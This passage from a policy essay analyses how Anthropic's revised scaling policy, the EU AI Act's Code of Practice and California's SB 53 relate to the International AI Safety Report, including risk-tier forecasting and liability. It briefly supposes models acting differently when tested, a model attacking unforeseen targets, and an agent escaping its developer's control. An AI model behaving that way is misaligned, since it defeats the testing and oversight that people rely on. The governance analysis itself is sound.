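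Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) gives two reasons that concern evidence. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that it supported didn't settle the question. Anthropic also cites a report in which the research organisation RAND describes the highest level of protection against theft as "currently not possible". RAND is neither a government nor an international body, so its report isn't an external assessment in the sense used here, but it shows that a company can use outside research to loosen a promise as well as to tighten one.

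Nobody outside Anthropic could stop the change. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to oversee its mission. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic followed its procedure, but that was little help to anyone who had relied on the pledge. A company that had promised to follow the international report could withdraw just as easily, and would probably face less criticism because few people would notice.

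Anthropic sets out its legal duties in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. When it published the framework, shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic said the policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company believes best practice should be. A reader who wants to know what an authority could enforce therefore has to start with the framework.

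### What European law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models on the market. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack, as activeMind.legal's *Article 55* sets out. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

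Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives little detail on how providers should meet its duties. The Code of Practice supplies it, and the European Commission and the member states have confirmed that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance. A provider that doesn't sign still has all the duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Signing doesn't prove compliance. Under Article 55, only complying with a European harmonised standard gives a provider the presumption that it has met its duties.

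Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lets them define "acceptable" themselves, but they need measurable risk tiers, a safety margin and a written justification. They must also give the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose AI, a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, redacted only where national security law requires it.

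Anthropic signed the EU's Code, whose measures on acceptable risk contain no exception for when competitors are careless. Anthropic is therefore still committed to part of the promise it dropped from its own policy. The measures don't specify whether a developer may call a risk acceptable because other companies' models pose it anyway, so the extent of that commitment depends on whether the AI Office would allow this.

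The chapter applies to few companies. Its chairs and vice-chairs assumed when writing it that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. The firm with the laboratory chatbot, which builds on someone else's open-weight model, is very unlikely to be one of them.

### Forecasting the next risk tier

The Code also requires a forecast, which few voluntary frameworks contain. For every systemic risk with tiers, signatories have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and use surveys or forecasts made with other developers, but they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. METR's example framework includes a section for these estimates.

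If a tier depends on the length of task a model can complete, a developer can make a rough forecast from the doubling time:

months until the next tier = doubling time × log₂(task length at the tier ÷ current task length)

Suppose a developer sets its next tier for loss of control at completing 24-hour software tasks four times out of five, and its best model now completes three-hour tasks at that rate. Task length has to grow eightfold, or double three times, which takes 12 months if it doubles every four months and 21 months if it doubles every seven. If the three-hour measurement could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the range widens to between 8 and 28 months.

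An external assessment can support the doubling time in such a forecast, but it is a poor source for the starting point. A developer that started from the February report, in which the best models completed tasks of about half an hour, would forecast 22 to 39 months and probably have its stronger safeguards ready too late.

The Code doesn't penalise signatories for forecasts that turn out wrong. Forecasts matter in practice because another rule requires signatories to reassess their framework at least every 12 months, taking into account the models they expect over the following 12 months. A developer that forecasts reaching the next tier in eight months would find it hard to justify having no plan for it. However, outsiders may never see the forecast, because signatories need to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

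### What California and other states require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must each publish a framework that describes their approach to ten subjects, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

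The law requires the developer to describe how it approaches such standards, but doesn't list any or set a minimum. The developer must then follow what it writes, because a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue to recover.

The developer may still change the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic wrote that the law keeps companies' commitments from being "abandoned quietly", though a company can still abandon them openly.

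California's penalties are also small compared with European ones. For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, a European fine of 3% would be $600 million. The California attorney general would have to prove 600 violations to reach the same sum.

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. The ban applies to smaller frontier developers too, although the penalty clause mentions only large ones. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

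Other states have followed with laws built around published safety frameworks, a trend that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls an emerging consensus. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also requires developers to undergo audits. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but they regulate who may carry out an audit and still don't require developers to have one. An audit can nevertheless help reduce a company's liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

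### Is a scientific assessment a "standard"?

The *International AI Safety Report* probably isn't an international standard under SB 53, although the law doesn't define "standard". If it were one, every large developer would have to describe its approach to incorporating the report into its framework.

The strongest evidence is the wording of the law, which requires a state department to review certain definitions every year in light of "scientific literature, and widely accepted national and international standards". The legislature would have had little reason to list both if a literature review were already a standard. Lawyers seem to read the term the same way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) paraphrases the clause as "national and international governance standards". According to Mondaq, California's new rules for auditors give the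 standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and NIST as examples. Such standards set out what an organisation should do or how it should measure something, and the international report does neither.

A lawyer could argue the opposite, because SB 53 must be read liberally to serve its purposes. One purpose is to make the public and policymakers aware of serious risks, and few documents do this with as much international support as the report. But a court that accepted this argument would still have to explain how a company can incorporate a text that contains no requirements. No court seems to have decided the question.

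The report is more likely to matter as evidence of "industry-consensus best practices", because its chapter on risk management describes what developers do. If nearly all developers used a certain safeguard and one didn't, the attorney general could cite the report to show that a consensus existed. The developer could reply that a common practice isn't necessarily a good one, and that the report only describes the practice.

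### How a non-binding report can matter in law

An assessment that no company has to follow can still have legal effects in at least four ways. Each depends partly on a legal text and partly on an argument that someone would have to win.

| Route | What the text contains | What someone would have to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | The Code: signatories take outside information into account when they list risks | A careful search would have included this report |
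| State of the art | The AI Act and the Code: evaluation methods have to reflect it | The report shows what the state of the art was |
| Foreseeable harm | SB 53: a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" one | The report's warning made this harm foreseeable |
| False claims | SB 53: no materially misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk | The claim to follow the report misled people about something important |

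Signatories use the Code, which isn't itself a law, to show that they comply with one. When they compile their list of risks, they have to consider relevant information from the same bodies that METR's template lists, such as the AI Office. The measure that requires this doesn't name the international report, but signatories could still find the report through the literature reviews that the Code suggests as a way to gather information about a risk. A signatory may choose other methods, but if it reviewed the literature and missed the field's best-known synthesis, it would have trouble defending its search as adequate.

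A signatory also has to update its report on a model after release if new developments suggest that its risk assessment is materially inaccurate. Such developments could well include a government test in which the model attacked targets that it had never attacked in the developer's own tests.

The safety chapter defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A synthesis report can show that researchers knew of a method by the report's evidence cut-off. If the February 2026 report describes a way to test for evaluation awareness, a developer can't easily claim a year later that nobody had thought of one, but the report can't show that the method was still the best available at that point. It is therefore better evidence that a company had fallen behind the state of the art than that it had kept up.

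In one place, the Code requires signatories to describe how far their security measures "align with relevant international standards or other relevant guidance", and it names RAND's report on protecting model weights as the example. Signatories don't have to follow the report, but they can't leave the subject out. The EU could use the international report in the same way by naming it in a measure on identifying risks.

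National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that a person injured by an AI product can't sue the developer for failing to comply with SB 53. But the law leaves other legal duties in place, including the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. A negligence case depends partly on whether the company could have foreseen the harm, and a warning from more than 100 experts makes it harder to claim that it couldn't. The injured person would still have to show that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm.

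If an agent escaped the company's control in early 2026, the company's lawyers would cite the same report in its defence, quoting the statement that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control.

Liability based on what a company knew may discourage companies from keeping records. A dated note that the safety team read a finding and did nothing proves that the company knew about it. But not reading the report is a weak defence, because courts generally also consider what a reasonable company would have known. A note explaining why the finding didn't apply to the product will usually help the company more than having no note.

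**False claims.** Unlike the other three routes, a company can avoid this one by never mentioning the report. A large developer that publicly claims to follow the report takes on a legal risk under SB 53 if the claim concerns catastrophic risk. For smaller companies and other subjects, one could argue that general laws against deceptive advertising apply.

### Three sentences a company might publish

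Suppose that a company wants to mention the 2026 report on its website and is choosing between three sentences.

A company can truthfully say that its safety practices are informed by the *International AI Safety Report* if the report affected what the company does. It isn't enough that an employee read the executive summary. To prove the claim, the company needs at least one dated record that connects a finding to a decision, such as a new row in the risk register or a test that it repeated under more realistic conditions. A deliberate decision not to act can count too, if the company wrote down its reasons.

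A company's claim that its safety practices are "consistent with the *International AI Safety Report*" is almost always literally true, because the report makes no recommendations and so rules out hardly any practice. A company that did nothing about biological weapons wouldn't contradict the report, which only describes the danger. But most readers will take the claim to mean that the company deals with the risks in the report. To support that meaning, the company needs to compare its practices with all eight risks, explain why it leaves any out, and name the edition it used. Publishing the result of that comparison would be better than claiming consistency. The firm with the laboratory chatbot could write: "We compared our risk register with the February 2026 edition. The register covers five of the eight risks, and we explain below why we left out the other three."

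A company should not say that its safety practices are "compliant with the *International AI Safety Report*." No evidence can support that claim, because the report contains no requirements. The claim also suggests that somebody has checked the company against a set of requirements. If a large developer in California made it about catastrophic risk, the attorney general could argue that it was materially misleading. The developer could try to rely on the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but anyone who had opened the report would know that there was nothing to comply with.

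It helps to date the two statements that can be true, because they can later become false. A company that acted on the report in March 2026 but removed the safeguard in October can't still say in November that the report informs its practices, unless it can point to other decisions the report informed.

### Compliant but careless, careful but in breach

A developer can comply fully with SB 53 and still ignore a risk that the report describes at length. If scammers used its chatbot to write messages that cost a million people $2,000 each, the total damage would be $2 billion, twice the threshold in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. But the definition requires the damage to come from a single incident, and it covers theft by an AI system only if no human meaningfully supervises the system. These would be separate frauds directed by humans, so the developer's framework wouldn't have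 to mention them, although criminal use of AI-generated content is one of the report's eight risks.

The same developer would have more to do in Europe. The Code's examples of possible systemic risks go well beyond weapons and cyberattacks, and include public mental health, economic security and non-consensual intimate images. A signatory may conclude that one of these isn't a systemic risk of its model, but it has to consider each one first.

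A company can also take the report seriously and break the law. Suppose that a large developer reads that models may behave differently in tests and adds a promise to its framework to repeat its main safety tests before each release in a setting that looks like real use. A competitor then announces a new model, and the developer releases its own a week before the repeated tests are finished. The developer has violated its framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. Another developer that never promised to repeat the tests would face no penalty for skipping them.

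SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to keep ambitious promises out of their legally binding framework. This may be one advantage of Anthropic's decision to have two documents, although the company says it wants to keep its voluntary policy short and focused on the most important measures. The separation doesn't protect the company completely, because the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers false statements in the voluntary policy.

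Companies can also break laws on subjects that the report doesn't cover, such as discrimination.

### Should assessments become duties?

Legislators could turn findings into duties, for example by requiring every developer to test for the dangers in the latest edition of the report. Anthropic's revision is one of the best arguments for doing so, because a law would bind its competitors too. In the revised policy, Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers. It has since proposed that governments should be able to block dangerous models and impose fines linked to global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

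Existing duties also leave a large gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 doesn't require developers to reduce the risks they find, or anyone to verify what developers write. California's government seems to agree that the law needs strengthening. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), it published recommendations on 18 November 2026 under which the state would set baseline standards, companies would undergo independent testing from training to deployment, and the state could order a model shut down in an emergency. OpenAI had already asked in August for an amendment requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.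 That request followed the attack on Hugging Face and addresses the kind of failure the attack exposed.

The main argument against copying a report's thresholds into law is that the evidence changes faster than the law. The chairs and vice-chairs of the Code's safety chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years. In that time, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow 64-fold if it doubled every four months, or 11-fold if it doubled every seven. A threshold copied into a statute would soon be far too low or no longer measure anything useful. For this reason, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53's flexibility as an advantage, because companies can fill in its requirements as they establish best practices.

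Giving the report a binding role could also make it harder for experts from many countries to agree on an assessment. If any sentence could become a legal duty for American or Chinese companies, governments and developers would have a strong reason to fight over the wording. The writers would probably still be formally free to decide what the report says, but they would face much more pressure.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *Trust but Verify*, published that November by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They start from the same evidence dilemma as the international report. They want developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check the claims. On this view, SB 53 is a way to produce evidence for later laws. They also write that California needs better evaluation, more information about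 serious incidents and a response to AI systems that improve themselves.

The Carnegie report's writers have firsthand knowledge of the subject, which is useful but means they aren't detached observers. One of them, Stephen Clare, was also a lead writer of the international report. Since working on the Carnegie report, another writer has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and a third contributor has moved to the California office that receives developers' incident reports.

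The trust-but-verify approach works only if someone verifies, and so far there is little legal duty to do so. The first version of California's bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, contained a section on outside audits that SB 53 leaves out. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, expects such provisions to return eventually, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Binding federal rules look harder to achieve. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin considers 60 Senate votes for an AI bill possible after the November elections, but the president could veto it. Overriding the veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, where the Democrats won at least 250 seats.

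Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites people familiar with the plan who say the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Such a body could act faster than a legislature, and its members know how their models work. It would also help with the problem Anthropic describes, if competitors agreed to the same minimum and kept to it.

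The new body could matter legally even if membership is voluntary. A rule that the three companies agreed on would be an obvious candidate for an "industry-consensus best practice" under SB 53. It could also meet the Code's definition of best practice, which depends on what providers accept. The developers would then help write the standard that authorities use to judge them. Their influence would be more limited in Europe, because the Code often requires the state of the art, which by definition goes beyond best practice.

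An assessment from outside the industry could help reveal flaws in such a standard. If the new body's rule for testing agents ignored evaluation awareness, a regulator could cite the international report to show that the problem was already well known. Legislators could also impose a much smaller duty than compliance by requiring large developers to state, within a few months of each new edition of the report, which findings apply to their models and what they did about them. The report would still make no recommendations, and a company could still do nothing, but it would have to say so in a document that the attorney general can check for misleading statements.
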